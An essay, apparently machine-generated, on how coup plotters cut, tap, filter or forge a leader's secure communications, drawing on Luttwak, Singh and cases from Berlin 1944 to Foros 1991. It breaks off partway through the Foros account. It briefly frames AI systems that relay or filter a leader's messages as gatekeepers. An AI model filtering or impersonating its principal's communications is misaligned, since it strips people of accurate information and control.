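# Cutting a leader's secure communications in palace coups, and what AI would change

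## Why a leader's communications matter in a palace coup

In a palace coup, members of the ruling group, such as ministers, generals, relatives or bodyguards, remove the leader with little or no fighting outside that group. They generally want to replace the leader but keep the state they work in. A palace coup differs from a revolution, in which crowds bring the government down from outside, and from a self-coup, in which a sitting leader tries to seize powers that the constitution denies him.

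Coups, including those by army units from outside the palace, were common in the later twentieth century. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh counted 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. According to Lawfare's account of the book, he found that 80% of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 50% of those in Asia had at least one attempt in that period.

Insiders start with an advantage because they already run parts of the state that the leader relies on. Edward Luttwak (2016) builds his definition of a coup around this advantage in *Coup d’État*, a handbook he first published in 1968. By his definition, plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to take control of the rest away from the government.

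Two such segments, the protective agency and the network administrator, are very close to a leader. The protective agency is the service that guards him, such as Russia's Federal Protective Service or South Korea's Presidential Security Service. The network administrator is the body or person able to connect, disconnect, monitor or erase accounts and lines on the secure network, which is the closed, usually encrypted telephone and data system that a state's senior officials use to talk to one another. Where the protective agency is also the network administrator, the leader's guards control his secure communications.

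Luttwak argues that palace forces are potentially the most dangerous of all, simply because they are nearest to the ruler. Rulers respond by putting a son or nephew in command of them, and by keeping several armed services that have no joint headquarters and little contact with one another. As a warning, he cites South Korea, which merged the security units of its army, navy and air force into a single Defense Security Command in October 1977 under American pressure. Two years later, after President Park Chung Hee was assassinated, its commander, General Chun Doo Hwan, used it to take power.

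Writing on coups has focused mostly on guards and guns. A leader's secure communications are a less obvious target, and how much they matter depends on what he gets from them. What he gets from them is also relevant to AI systems, which can now write a leader's briefings and pass on his orders.

### What a line carries, and what its administrator can do to it

During a palace coup, a president uses his secure telephone to give orders and to learn what is happening, such as which regiment has left barracks or which minister has stopped answering. The secure line also helps to prove that the orders are his. Authentication is how a recipient checks that a message comes from the leader. On a closed network, much of this checking happens before anyone speaks, because only a few people have such a telephone and an operator may know them all. If the president borrows a gardener's mobile phone, he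 can still give the same order, but the colonel who answers has less reason to believe him.

That proof matters because a bureaucracy, as Luttwak describes it, carries out an order if it comes from the appropriate source at the appropriate level, and armies and police forces do so even more rigidly. An order whose origin is in doubt may therefore have little effect, however sensible its content.

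The fourth thing a leader needs is public presence, meaning that soldiers, officials and citizens can see and hear him. This is independent of the other three, since a leader may have a working telephone but no television studio, or a camera crew but no way to reach the commander of the capital's garrison. Isolation is the loss of the means to send orders, receive news or be seen and heard. It can happen without a plot, as when a sick leader stops taking calls, and a commander in the provinces may be unable to tell whether the leader is ill or under arrest.

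An administrator can interfere in four ways, the crudest of which is to cut the line. A cut takes away news, orders and proof together, but it also warns the leader, who notices a dead telephone at once. He still cannot easily tell what kind of trouble he faces. Luttwak advises plotters to preserve that uncertainty, because a government that cannot tell a mutiny from a guerrilla war or a foreign invasion does not know how to respond.

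Interception means listening to a channel while leaving it working, so the leader loses nothing he would notice. It lets plotters learn whom he suspects and which units he means to call on. Interception can also save him, because plotters must agree beforehand on who does what and who gets which post, and a loyal listener can overhear those discussions. But as Luttwak points out, whoever spies on the plotters is in the best position to join them.

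A gatekeeper is a person, office or system that filters a leader's communications by deciding what reaches him and what goes out. A filtered leader still receives calls and papers, and he may go on governing based on someone else's account of the country. In an AI-mediated channel, an AI system does part of this filtering by selecting, summarising, drafting or translating messages, or by carrying out instructions.

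Impersonation is presenting false words or orders as the leader's own, whether in a typed decree or a forged recording. It exploits subordinates' habit of obeying the leader, which cutting communications only interrupts. A brigade that would stay in place without orders will march if it receives one that looks genuine.

All four depend on the leader using the administrator's lines. The administrator does not control a private mobile or a foreign television crew, so if a plot relies on him alone, the leader can still communicate through them.

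### Luttwak's telephones and Singh's broadcasts

Luttwak argues that plotters must deny the government the use of its own telecommunications, to paralyse its reaction and keep it from deploying the forces it still controls. They also arrest the people who would call for help and block the roads that troops would use to reach them.

Luttwak's example is the Left Socialist Revolutionaries' rising against the Bolsheviks in Moscow in July 1918. They had won over some army detachments and part of the Cheka, the Bolshevik security police. They arrested the Cheka's head, Felix Dzerzhinsky, and took the telegraph office but not the telephone office. While they sent cables across Russia asking for political support, Lenin telephoned his fighting units, which crushed the rising. Luttwak says only that Lenin's access to the telephone was part of the reason the rising failed, which seems appropriately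 cautious for a single case.

Luttwak concludes that plotters must cover every communications network, which is hard because security forces often have their own. Ghana's police in 1967 had 63 fixed wireless stations, six mobile ones and numerous portable sets. Plotters need only disable such facilities briefly, not occupy them, and Luttwak thinks this is easier and safer from the inside. One cooperative technician can silence a radio station that would otherwise require a full assault team, which is a small-scale version of the administrator's power.

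Singh starts with what an officer wants when he hears that a coup has begun. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice of side. Concern for themselves and their soldiers pushed them towards the side more likely to win. Singh rejects two other views of coups, which Danny Orbach (2017) describes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book. One, which Orbach associates above all with Luttwak, treats a coup as a battle that the more competent side wins. The other treats it as a violent election in which officers vote for the cause they prefer.

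Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. Suppose one colonel wants to keep the president and another wants him gone, but both would rather be on the same side than fight each other. Two outcomes are then stable, both colonels backing the president or both backing the plotters. Which one comes about depends on what each colonel expects the other to do. If each expects the other to join the plotters, both will join, including the one who wanted to keep the president.

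An officer therefore needs to know what other officers believe, and what they think he believes, as well as the facts. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A broadcast creates common knowledge because each listener can assume that the rest are listening too. Singh takes much of his argument about common knowledge from Michael Chwe's book *Rational Ritual*, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes.

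Singh applied the idea to Venezuela in 2019, when the opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the army to rise against President Nicolás Maduro. In an interview that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), he said a tweet would not work because a unit commander who saw it could not know how many other officers had seen it. The commander also had good reason to suspect that few had, since following Guaidó's account would mark a soldier as a traitor. Viral messages also spread too slowly for coups, which happen in hours. Guaidó's dawn video did show soldiers, but they were low-ranking and stood behind him, so other officers learned almost nothing from it about which side the army was on.

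The content of a broadcast matters as much as its reach. Plotters should say "We've already won", in Singh's words quoted by the Kellogg Institute, rather than ask for help. Singh says in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that such claims are usually premature, and that plotters make them to bring about what they describe. He calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook, which describes it as a bluff to convince senior officers that most of the army has already defected.

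Luttwak and Singh overlap more than the labels suggest. Luttwak also wants plotters to seize the broadcasting station, and he calls control of the mass media their most important weapon for establishing their authority after the coup. When the King of Greece attempted a counter-coup in late 1967, Radio Larissa carried his messages on a weak transmitter and an unusual wavelength, which made them sound like an appeal for help instead of a show of authority. The example would also support Singh's argument, but he thinks the broadcast matters during the fight, when it decides who wins.

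Luttwak and Singh disagree about what cutting a leader's communications does. In Luttwak's account, some troops are loyal, and the cut stops the leader's marching orders from reaching them. In Singh's account, few troops are simply loyal, and the cut matters because it stops the leader from showing everyone at once that he is still in charge. If a leader can ring every commander privately while the plotters hold the only television station, he is in a strong position by Luttwak's account, much like Lenin's. By Singh's account, each commander may hear him out, wonder what the others have heard, and wait. If the leader is instead on every screen but cannot telephone anyone, he is well placed by Singh's account, but by Luttwak's his brigades stay in barracks.

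The evidence does not fully settle this. Singh finds a strong correlation between success and the plotters' ability to project control, but plotters who can seize a television station are often already the stronger side, so the correlation may partly measure strength. Orbach adds that seven of the eight cases Singh studied in depth come from Ghana and the other from the Soviet Union, and that the sample begins only in 1950. Francesco Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. If he is right, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept more than any feature of the regime. Comparing coups with and without a cut to the leader's lines would then reveal little about what the cut achieved, because plotters who cannot cut the lines may wait until they have some other advantage.

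Capozza's model supports Singh on one point and Luttwak on another. It treats a coup as a coordination problem among the elite, in which the number of people on each side does not matter. But in the model, a person's influence depends on arms, command and proximity. An official who runs the leader's switchboard has no arms and may command only a few technicians, but he works very close to the leader.

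Parts of both theories are also dated. In the preface to his 2016 edition, Luttwak concedes that seizing "the radio station" no longer gains plotters much, since even a small country may have a dozen and social media have taken over much of the audience. His chapter on planning still puts the mass media first. Orbach similarly criticizes Singh's emphasis on the single broadcast, which did not save the Turkish plotters of 2016.

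### What silence tells a commander

Singh's theory implies that a leader's silence can do harm even when the leader has no urgent orders to give. A small calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how much.

A commander is 90% sure that the leader is in control. He will obey the leader only while that figure stays above 50%. Then several hours pass without a word from the capital. If the leader is in control, silence of that length has a probability of 0.05, since a leader who can speak on such a night has every reason to. If the leader has lost control, its probability is 0.9. Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should shift a belief, gives:

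P(in control | silence) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.045 / 0.135 = 1/3

Out of a thousand such nights, the leader would be in control on 900 and silent on 45 of those. He would not be in control on the other 100, and would be silent on 90 of those. He would therefore be in control on only 45 of the 135 silent nights. When a commander hears nothing, his confidence that the leader is in control falls from 90% to 33%, and he changes sides, although nobody has threatened or argued with him.

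The 50% threshold is right for a commander who would suffer equally from deserting a leader who survives and from standing by one who falls. If the leader's revenge would be three times as bad as the plotters', the threshold falls to 25%, so the commander still obeys when the leader has a one-in-three chance of surviving. Capozza finds something similar for plotters. A reputation for savagery helps them, up to a point, because undecided people hurry to join before a purge can reach them.

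Other changes to the numbers also weaken the effect. A commander who began at 99% would still be about 85% sure after the same silence. Silence is weaker evidence when the leader often disappears for hours. If it has a probability of 0.3 even when he is in control, a commander with the original starting confidence ends at 75% and stays put. The commander should also raise that probability if he knows that a few technicians could have cut off a leader whom the army still supports, because whoever controls the exchange may not control the country.

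The arithmetic also leaves out the other commanders. Each knows only that his own telephone is dead and cannot be sure that his colleagues' telephones are dead too. Silence on a closed network is therefore private evidence, whereas everyone can see that an expected television address has not aired. By Singh's reasoning, plotters who cut the lines still need to make an announcement to turn many private doubts into a shared belief. Officers could find out sooner by asking one another, but rulers who fear coups discourage contact among their separate forces, as Luttwak describes. That makes it harder for loyal commanders to reassure one another when they stop hearing from the leader.

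Leaders can also use communications to look stronger than they are. Chris Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2011) models a regime that can pay for propaganda to make its overthrow look harder than it is. The model is about citizens, who know less than the regime does about its strength, but officers are often in the same position. Cutting a leader's communications takes this tool away whether the leader is weak or strong.

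### Where the lever has no grip

Cutting a leader's communications hinders only subordinates who wait for the leader's orders. A garrison with standing instructions to defend the capital can move even when the telephones are dead. According to Luttwak, officials in the best-organised states share enough of an idea of what is proper to use discretion about the orders they carry out, and he thinks a coup is very difficult there. Such officials may resist plotters who control every line of communication, and they may refuse a forged order even if it arrives through the correct channel.

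Cutting the leader's communications also achieves nothing if the commanders already back the plotters. An officer who put the leader's chances at 20% before the silence has already changed sides, and one who has joined the plot is not basing his loyalty on those chances at all. If the whole high command has turned, a working telephone only lets the leader find out.

Conviction can matter more than either theory of the telephone's role allows. Orbach argues this against Singh, using the rising of February 1936 in Tokyo. Junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into the centre of the city and killed several political and military leaders. On the first day the army's senior leadership was divided, and undecided officers showed signs of expecting the rebels to win. Emperor Hirohito then ordered his generals to put the rising down and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself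 if they did not. Even the rebels regarded his authority as divine. The rising collapsed within three days, and it lasted that long only because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in central Tokyo.

Orbach takes this as proof that ideology matters. It does, but the emperor's authority had effect only because his order reached the generals and they knew it was his. If the rebels had controlled his communications, the same belief in his divinity might have helped them, because they could have claimed to act for an emperor who had not contradicted them.

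Silencing a leader also leaves everyone else free to talk. In August 1991, while Mikhail Gorbachev was cut off in his holiday residence at Foros, Boris Yeltsin could still reach the public and the army. The plotters had more force than Yeltsin, but by Singh's account, as Orbach reports it, Yeltsin's side persuaded the country that the plotters were decrepit and that their troops were deserting them, until the plotters half believed it themselves and called off their attack on the parliament.

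## Telephones and switchboards in coups from 1944 to 1981

Few plotters have been better placed to cut off a leader than General Erich Fellgiebel. In 1938 he became head of the German army's signal corps and of communications at the Armed Forces High Command, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Erich Fellgiebel*. Ludwig Beck and Franz Halder, who served in turn as chief of the army's general staff, put him in contact with officers who opposed Hitler. Although the plotters of 20 July 1944 therefore had the man who ran the network on their side, he managed only a brief and partial block of communications.

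### Fellgiebel's block, 20 July 1944

Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg, chief of staff to the commander of the Reserve Army, was to leave a bomb at the Wolf's Lair, Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, and fly back to Berlin. Fellgiebel would cut off the headquarters' communications. The plotters in Berlin would then announce that Hitler was dead and use an existing emergency plan, Valkyrie, to take over the capital with Reserve Army troops.

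Fellgiebel had warned the others not to expect much from the block. According to Spartacus Educational's *Erich Fellgiebel*, there was a central communications hub, but the army, the air force, the SS and the Foreign Office each had their own lines. He also had to leave the troops at the front in touch with their commanders. He thought he could isolate the headquarters only for a limited time, and only if he did exactly the right thing at the right moment.

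Hitler had helped to keep the army's and air force's signal services separate. Taylor, in a popular history article, puts the army's signal troops at 200,000 in June 1944 and the air force's at 400,000. Fellgiebel and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, both complained to Hitler about the duplication, but he trusted the air force more than the army and did not change the arrangement. Separate signal services protected Hitler's telephones much as separate armed services protect the rulers in Luttwak's account.

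The bomb exploded at 12:42 p.m., according to WW2 on Deadline's *The July 20 plot on Hitler's life* (2020), and Hitler survived with minor injuries. Fellgiebel, who was at the headquarters, tried to impose the communications block anyway. It began at about 1:30 p.m., according to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned history blog and so weak evidence for exact times. Just before the block began, Fellgiebel and a fellow plotter named Hahn got word to Berlin that the attempt had failed. General Fritz Thiele, a signals officer, took the message and told General Friedrich Olbricht, one of the plot's leaders in Berlin. The message lacked detail, and neither man acted on it.

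*Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group*, in German History in Documents and Images, notes that Stauffenberg was meanwhile on his way to Berlin, believing he had killed Hitler. The communications block probably hurt the plotters in those hours as much as it hurt Hitler, because those in Berlin had a vague report of failure and could not easily ask Fellgiebel what he meant.

The plotters sent out their orders by teleprinter later that day. The Deutsches Historisches Museum holds a draft that opens by declaring Hitler dead. It bears the name of Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben, whom the plotters hoped front-line troops would still obey. Another message ordered troops to occupy transmitters, telegraph offices and telephone exchanges. The plotters were therefore only starting to seize the national network hours after the explosion, while Hitler's signals officers were restoring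 his communications.

The plotters then lost control of Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the guard troops in Berlin. By the usual account, Remer was sealing off the government district on their orders when he went to see Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Goebbels had a working telephone and got through to the Wolf's Lair. Hitler asked Remer whether he recognised his voice. Remer had met Hitler before and did recognise it. Hitler told him to put down the rising. The communications block had therefore ended by early evening at the latest.

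German radio also announced that evening that Hitler had survived an attack. His own speech was broadcast about twelve hours after the explosion, too late to have defeated the coup in Berlin, which had already collapsed. The call to Remer did more to defeat it, and it worked because Remer, a major who was unsure whose orders he was following, accepted a familiar voice as sufficient authentication.

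A longer block might have given the plotters time to arrest Goebbels and take the radio stations, but the main claim in their orders, that Hitler was dead, would still have been false. They had planned to isolate his headquarters after killing him, but Fellgiebel had to try to cut off its communications while Hitler was still alive.

### Khrushchev's working telephone, October 1964

The colleagues who removed Nikita Khrushchev in October 1964 included Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB, who controlled both Khrushchev's bodyguards and the government telephone lines. This put him in a much better position than Fellgiebel to isolate a leader. But the accounts of Khrushchev's fall do not establish that Semichastny cut any lines, and the plan needed at least one line to keep working.

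Khrushchev had flown south on 2 October to a newly built dacha at Pitsunda on the Black Sea, according to *Khrushchev in Retirement* in *Dissent*. The Soviet historian Roy Medvedev, whose account appears both there and in Farquharson (2020), describes him at the dacha as full of energy and busy with foreign delegations. On 12 October three cosmonauts went into orbit, and the flight controllers were in constant telephone contact with him.

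That evening his colleagues in the Presidium, the party's ruling body, telephoned and asked him to come back for a meeting. Memoirs differ on whether Leonid Brezhnev or Mikhail Suslov made the call. Khrushchev flew to Moscow the next day with Anastas Mikoyan, a Presidium member who was on holiday nearby. The Presidium attacked his record over two days, and on 14 October the Central Committee voted him out. Cutting off his telephone at Pitsunda would have alarmed him, and his colleagues wanted him in Moscow so that his removal would look like an ordinary party decision.

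Khrushchev had already received a warning, which also came from telephone calls. A man named Galyukov had overheard parts of calls from Nikolai Ignatov, a senior official, to Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny, and concluded that they meant to oust Khrushchev before November. He told Khrushchev's son Sergei during a walk of almost two hours in the woods outside Moscow, as Sergei recalls in Time's *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall*. Galyukov was sure that his own telephone was bugged, and Sergei writes that the lines into his father's apartment were bugged too.

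Khrushchev asked Mikoyan to look into the warning, and did so in front of Podgorny, whom Galyukov had named as a plotter. In the memoir as Time printed it, Mikoyan heard Galyukov out while Sergei took notes. Galyukov said that Ignatov was growing agitated because Khrushchev had not yet left for Pitsunda, and guessed that the plot would begin in earnest once Khrushchev left. Khrushchev went on holiday anyway. He still had his telephone and, at that stage, his access to news, but he did not act on what he heard.

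Parts of this story are better supported than others. The party's own records cover the meetings of 13 and 14 October and the charges against Khrushchev. The account of the bugged apartment comes from his son's memoir. For the KGB's role, historians depend heavily on Semichastny himself. Sniegon's *Making Sense of the Soviet Communist Dictatorship and the Cold War* assembles his story from about 200 hours of interviews between 1993 and 1999. By then some thirty years had passed, and Semichastny may have remembered his own role in Khrushchev's removal too favorably. American intelligence offers little help. In the CIA's *The Soviet Political Scene*, dated 31 December 1964, analysts were still reviewing the evidence on why Khrushchev had fallen.

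If Semichastny did restrict the lines once Khrushchev was back in Moscow, it probably changed little, because many of the people whose support Khrushchev needed were in the room attacking him. Semichastny's control of the lines was more useful as insurance, because it let the plotters hold a long meeting without worrying that Khrushchev would ring a loyal general during a break.

### Listening to Seoul's commanders, 12 December 1979

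In Seoul, the plotters used the telephones mostly to listen in on calls. After President Park was assassinated in October 1979, the army's chief of staff, General Chung Seung-hwa, also served as martial law commander. General Chun Doo-hwan led the Defense Security Command, the merged service that Luttwak cites as a warning. It watched other officers, among other duties, and could tap their telephones.

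According to The Korea Times (2024), Chun's group rebelled after learning that Chung planned to move Chun to a field command. On the night of 12 December, Chun had Chung arrested, and soldiers died in a gun battle with troops who came to Chung's aid. General Roh Tae-woo, one of Chun's backers, brought his troops to Seoul from the border with North Korea. Chun now controlled the army, but President Choi Kyu-hah stayed in office for the time being, and Chun took the presidency later.

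Jang Tae-wan, who led the Capital Defense Command, the garrison protecting Seoul, was trying to stop Chun that night. When he reached his headquarters at about 8 p.m., three of his colonels were missing. He guessed at once that Hanahoe, a private network of officers around Chun, was responsible, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Woo Kyung-yoon, who expressed frustration over Seung-hwa Jeong's failed promotion*. Jang ordered his men to rescue Chung. The telephone connection to Chung's residence was dead, and neither army headquarters nor the defence ministry had an accurate picture of events, The Asia Business Daily's *Jang Taewan Was Arrested by a Subordinate He Entrusted with Command* reports.

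Chun's side was much better informed, because it used wiretaps to follow the movements of both army headquarters and Jang's command. What the plotters heard convinced them that they must not hesitate, and they went back to the prime minister's residence to press the president to approve what they had done.

Jang kept calling units to ask for troops. Some commanders who had promised to help now told him they had no orders from above, and others left their posts to avoid his calls, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Park Jong-gyu abandoned Kim Orang, who collapsed bleeding*. Generals on Chun's side also complained to the deputy chief of staff, Yoon Sung-min, that the 9th Airborne Brigade was on the move, which Yoon had not known. He had earlier proposed that neither side deploy troops, because he feared heavy casualties in the capital. Troops on standby eventually returned to their unit,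 even as the 3rd Airborne Brigade was attacking the Special Forces Command to arrest its commander for Chun.

The complaint about the 9th Brigade shows an advantage of tapping lines over cutting them. Chun's generals, presumably because of the taps, knew about a threatening movement before the officer nominally in charge of the army did, and could ask him to stop it. If they had cut the army's lines, Jang could not have phoned for reinforcements, but they would no longer have known which units were answering him. They would also have lost their means of talking the other side out of fighting.

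These details come from a newspaper's retelling, so the extent of the tapping is less certain than Chung's arrest or the movement of Roh's troops. The taps also do not explain everything that went wrong for Jang, because his colonels had chosen Chun before Jang picked up the telephone. The commanders who said they had no orders may have been looking for an excuse, but the excuse was plausible because Chun was holding the chief of staff who should have given the orders.

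### The king's calls, 23 February 1981

In Spain, the plotters did not cut the telephones of the head of state, King Juan Carlos. At 6:22 p.m. on 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, stormed the Congress of Deputies and took the government hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch, commander of the Third Military Region, put troops on the streets. General Alfonso Armada, the army's deputy chief of staff and a former secretary of the royal household, hoped the crisis would make him head of a new government. The plot depended on other officers believing that the king approved.

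A witness lying on the floor of the parliament's switchboard room heard Tejero tell someone in Valencia by telephone that everything was in order. Tejero then ordered his men to cut the building's telephone and telegraph lines, according to a press report from the time, *El teniente coronel Tejero habló por teléfono con Valencia*. The cut was either incomplete or brief, because at about eight o'clock Sabino Fernández Campo, the king's secretary general, reached Tejero by telephone and asked why he had used the king's name. Tejero hung up. Transcripts in Telecinco's *Los documentos desclasificados del 23F* (2026) also show him talking to a civilian accomplice, Juan García Carrés, during the occupation.

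The plotters also failed to silence the radio. They had the microphones in the chamber muted, but the network Cadena SER kept its sound on, as the newspaper Ara recounts, and the king heard the assault live.

The palace exchange kept working throughout the night, though neither Fernández Campo's statement nor the palace's chronology identifies who ran it. According to Telecinco's *La llamada entre Juan Carlos I y Milans del Bosch el 23F* (2026), a manuscript that the authorities seized from one of the convicted officers describes leaving the king free as the coup's first mistake.

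The king himself telephoned the commanders of Spain's military regions, naval zones and air regions. Fernández Campo says this in a statement from the court file, published in Diario 16's *Sumario del 23-F* (1981), and adds that the Third Region was hard to reach. He puts the king's first conversation with Milans at about eight o'clock. The palace chronology, which the government declassified in February 2026, gives the time as 7:15, according to RTVE's *El 23F desde la Zarzuela* (2026). Milans assured the king that he was at his command and had acted to keep the peace.

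One of the most useful calls was to General Juste, who led the armoured division near Madrid. Juste asked whether Armada was at the palace. Fernández Campo told him that Armada was neither there nor expected, and Juste replied that this changed the situation. The plotters had intended Armada to be at the king's side that evening, where other officers would have taken his presence as a sign of royal consent. Juste could check because the telephone still worked. The king then turned down Armada's offer to come and explain events in person.

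The king also gave commanders a way to test later orders. At about eight he told General Antonio Elícegui in Zaragoza that someone was using his name falsely. He instructed Elícegui to take orders only from the joint chiefs of staff, and to call the king before carrying out any order he doubted. Muñoz Bolaños's *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F* takes the conversation from Elícegui's testimony. Calling back on a known line is a simple way to authenticate an order, but it only works while the leader can answer.

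Television took much longer. When the palace rang the head of the state broadcaster, he sounded odd, and the palace then learned that a cavalry unit had occupied his building. The head of the royal household rang the unit's colonel, who promised to withdraw it. The soldiers left at 9:30 p.m., and an hour later television announced that the king would speak. His message was broadcast at 1:12 a.m., almost seven hours after the assault, though Ara gives the time as 1:45.

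Eight minutes after the broadcast, by Fernández Campo's timing, the king ordered Milans to withdraw his units and said that after this message he could no longer turn back. He had told other commanders much the same in private calls, but he could later have denied those. After the broadcast, every officer in Spain knew the king's position and knew that the others knew it too. Milans said he would obey, and at 5:10 a.m. the palace received his telex confirming that the rising in Valencia was over.

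The working lines also protected the king against rumour. According to a declassified internal report by CESID (2026), the defence intelligence service of the time, CESID passed on to Madrid's regional commander a rumour that the king was a prisoner, and the commander then contacted the palace. If nobody had answered, he would have had reason to believe the rumour. CESID is not a neutral source, since another declassified document acknowledges that six CESID agents took part in the coup and tried to cover their tracks, as Telecinco reports.

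### Whether the telephones decided anything

Historians have disagreed about Spain's failed coup since it took place in 1981. Gifreu (1981), in *Estat, ordre(s) i serveis d'informació*, argues that the plotters failed because they did not control the country's main circuits of information, by which he means those used for gathering knowledge, passing orders, ordinary conversation and mass persuasion. The rest of the state could still run all of them while the government was captive. He also credits an earlier reform that had put the military chain of command under the joint chiefs of staff.

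Muñoz Bolaños argues that the coup failed because the army's senior generals were divided, and that those who wanted to join held back for fear of fighting their colleagues. He disputes the usual story that the king gave orders and the commanders obeyed. His best evidence is notes that General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the commander in Madrid, made that night on where the eleven regional commanders stood. Only three, including Quintana, were firmly loyal. Milans was in revolt, and the other seven had doubts or were waiting.

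Several of the seven were waiting for each other. Quintana thought that the commander in Barcelona would join the coup if Elícegui did, and that the one in Seville was waiting for the others. He thought the commander in the Balearics was waiting to see what happened and would side with Milans. If Quintana was right, an order from Elícegui to send his troops out would have led his region and Barcelona to join Valencia in revolt. Seville and the Balearics could have brought the total to five of the eleven regions, and Valladolid, where the commander also had doubts, could have made six. These are one man's impressions during a confusing night, but they look very like the coordination game that Singh describes.

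The telephone calls also bring the accounts of Gifreu and Muñoz Bolaños closer together. The army was divided, as Muñoz Bolaños argues, but its commanders learned of the division by telephone. Elícegui kept ringing Quintana to ask what he was going to do. Milans had reached Elícegui over the army's command network before the king did, so both sides were competing over the same lines. If no calls had come from the palace, Elícegui would have heard Milans say that the army should act, without hearing the king contradict him.

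The king's calls did not make Elícegui obedient. Elícegui summoned the civil governor to his headquarters and falsely claimed that the king had told him to. But the plotters needed him to move, so the king only had to keep him where he was. Singh's theory suggests that private calls may only keep commanders waiting, but in Spain several hours of waiting suited the king.

More documents may not settle the argument. Castro Berrojo (2015), in *Tres versiones sobre el golpe del 23-F… o alguna más*, discusses the rival versions of the coup, including the claim that the king instigated it, and the difficulty of getting access to the archives. According to Ara's *The documents of 23-F shore up the official version*, the 2026 release supports the official account but contains almost nothing on the planning.

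In the four cases, cutting the leader's lines had the best chance of changing the result in Spain, because so many commanders were undecided. It had the least chance in Khrushchev's fall, since his colleagues had agreed to remove him before anyone rang Pitsunda, and controlling the lines made a settled outcome safer. In Seoul, Chun's friends already held important posts, but loyal officers could still have called out enough troops to fight, and listening to their calls helped Chun prevent that. In Berlin, the coup failed chiefly because the bomb had not killed Hitler, and the news spread by telephone quickly enough to end the coup in a day.

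The plotters in the two successful coups, in Moscow and Seoul, had the most control over the telephone lines and seem to have left most of them working. Four cases are too few to show that listening works better than cutting, especially when historians remember them partly because someone made a dramatic telephone call. The plotters in Moscow and Seoul also had more support among influential people than Fellgiebel's friends or Tejero did, and an organisation trusted to run a state's telephones is likely to have other powerful allies.

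## Foros, August 1991: how Gorbachev was cut off

On 20 August 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev, the president of the Soviet Union, was due to sign a treaty that would have moved much of the central government's power to the republics. On 4 August he went on holiday to a state residence at Foros, on the Crimean coast. Two weeks later his telephones went dead as a delegation of officials arrived to demand that he declare a state of emergency or give up his powers. He refused. The next morning eight officials calling themselves the State Emergency Committee announced that he was ill and that Vice President Gennady Yanayev was taking over. The committee lasted until 21 August.

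Several of its members were people Gorbachev had appointed and relied on for advice, as Siegelbaum points out in *The August Coup*. They included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, whose agency both guarded Gorbachev and ran the government's special telephone lines.

The KGB could also listen to Gorbachev. On 29 and 30 July he talked with Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan about replacing Kryuchkov, Yazov and two other senior officials after the treaty was signed. In *Dva putcha i raspad SSSR*, a Gorbachev Foundation study, Chernyaev, Veber and colleagues (2011) argue that the KGB overheard this conversation and that it set off the coup. They are not neutral, since Anatoly Chernyaev, who led the team, was Gorbachev's aide and was with him at Foros.

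Gorbachev's telephone still worked on 17 August. That day he learned that the prime minister, Valentin Pavlov, had called a meeting of ministers to block the treaty, and he rang Pavlov's deputy to say how angry he was. The plotters met that evening and decided to act the next day.

### The afternoon of 18 August

The best evidence for that afternoon is the testimony of the officers who looked after the president's link to the nuclear forces. They later spoke to Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov, the prosecutors who investigated the plot. Tsypkin (2004) translates the relevant passages from the prosecutors' book in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*.

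Three of these officers were on duty in a guesthouse about 100 metres from Gorbachev's house. At 16:32 fault signals showed that their lines were dead, and their television screen went blank. A radio telephone still connected them to the government exchange at nearby Mukhalatka. Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, who commanded the watch, asked the staff there to connect him to his headquarters in Moscow. They replied that Mukhalatka had no communications with anybody. When the watch's signals officer asked why, they told him only that there was "a breakdown".

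At about 16:40 Vyacheslav Generalov, a KGB general and communications specialist who ran the leadership's holiday residences, knocked on the door. He took Kirillov to see General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces. Kirillov reported that communications had failed. Varennikov replied that this was how it should be, that it would last 24 hours, and that the president knew all about it. By Kirillov's account, Varennikov and his companions then left for the president's house. If Kirillov remembered the order correctly, the delegation had not yet put its demands to Gorbachev when Varennikov said that he knew.

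The exchange at Mukhalatka stopped answering after 17:00. Kirillov then asked General Yuri Plekhanov, head of the KGB directorate that guarded Soviet leaders, what was going on. "It's none of your business, keep on working," Plekhanov told him. Kirillov tried his direct line to Gorbachev, which was also dead. By 17:25 the delegation had left. Generalov stayed behind, and at about 19:00 he told Kirillov to bring all security questions to him.

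Other accounts give slightly different times. *Last days of the USSR begin today* (2011), an article reposted on a blog, says the delegation's cars reached the gates shortly before five, which is later than the time given for Kirillov's meeting with Varennikov. The time of the cut is more certain, because an exchange in Moscow also recorded that the link to the nuclear watch failed at 16:32.

It is less certain who gave the order. Plekhanov was at Foros with the delegation and his guards held the residence, but the KGB's special government communications service, headed by A. G. Beda, ran the lines. Both men answered to Kryuchkov.

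### What the operators wrote down

Some of Beda's orders survive in an operators' log that the weekly *Moscow News* printed a few weeks after the coup. Baranovsky (1991) presents the log with his own short notes in *The Soviet Government's Special Communications System During the Putsch*. The log begins at 17:55 on 18 August, almost an hour and a half after Gorbachev's lines failed, so it does not show who cut them.

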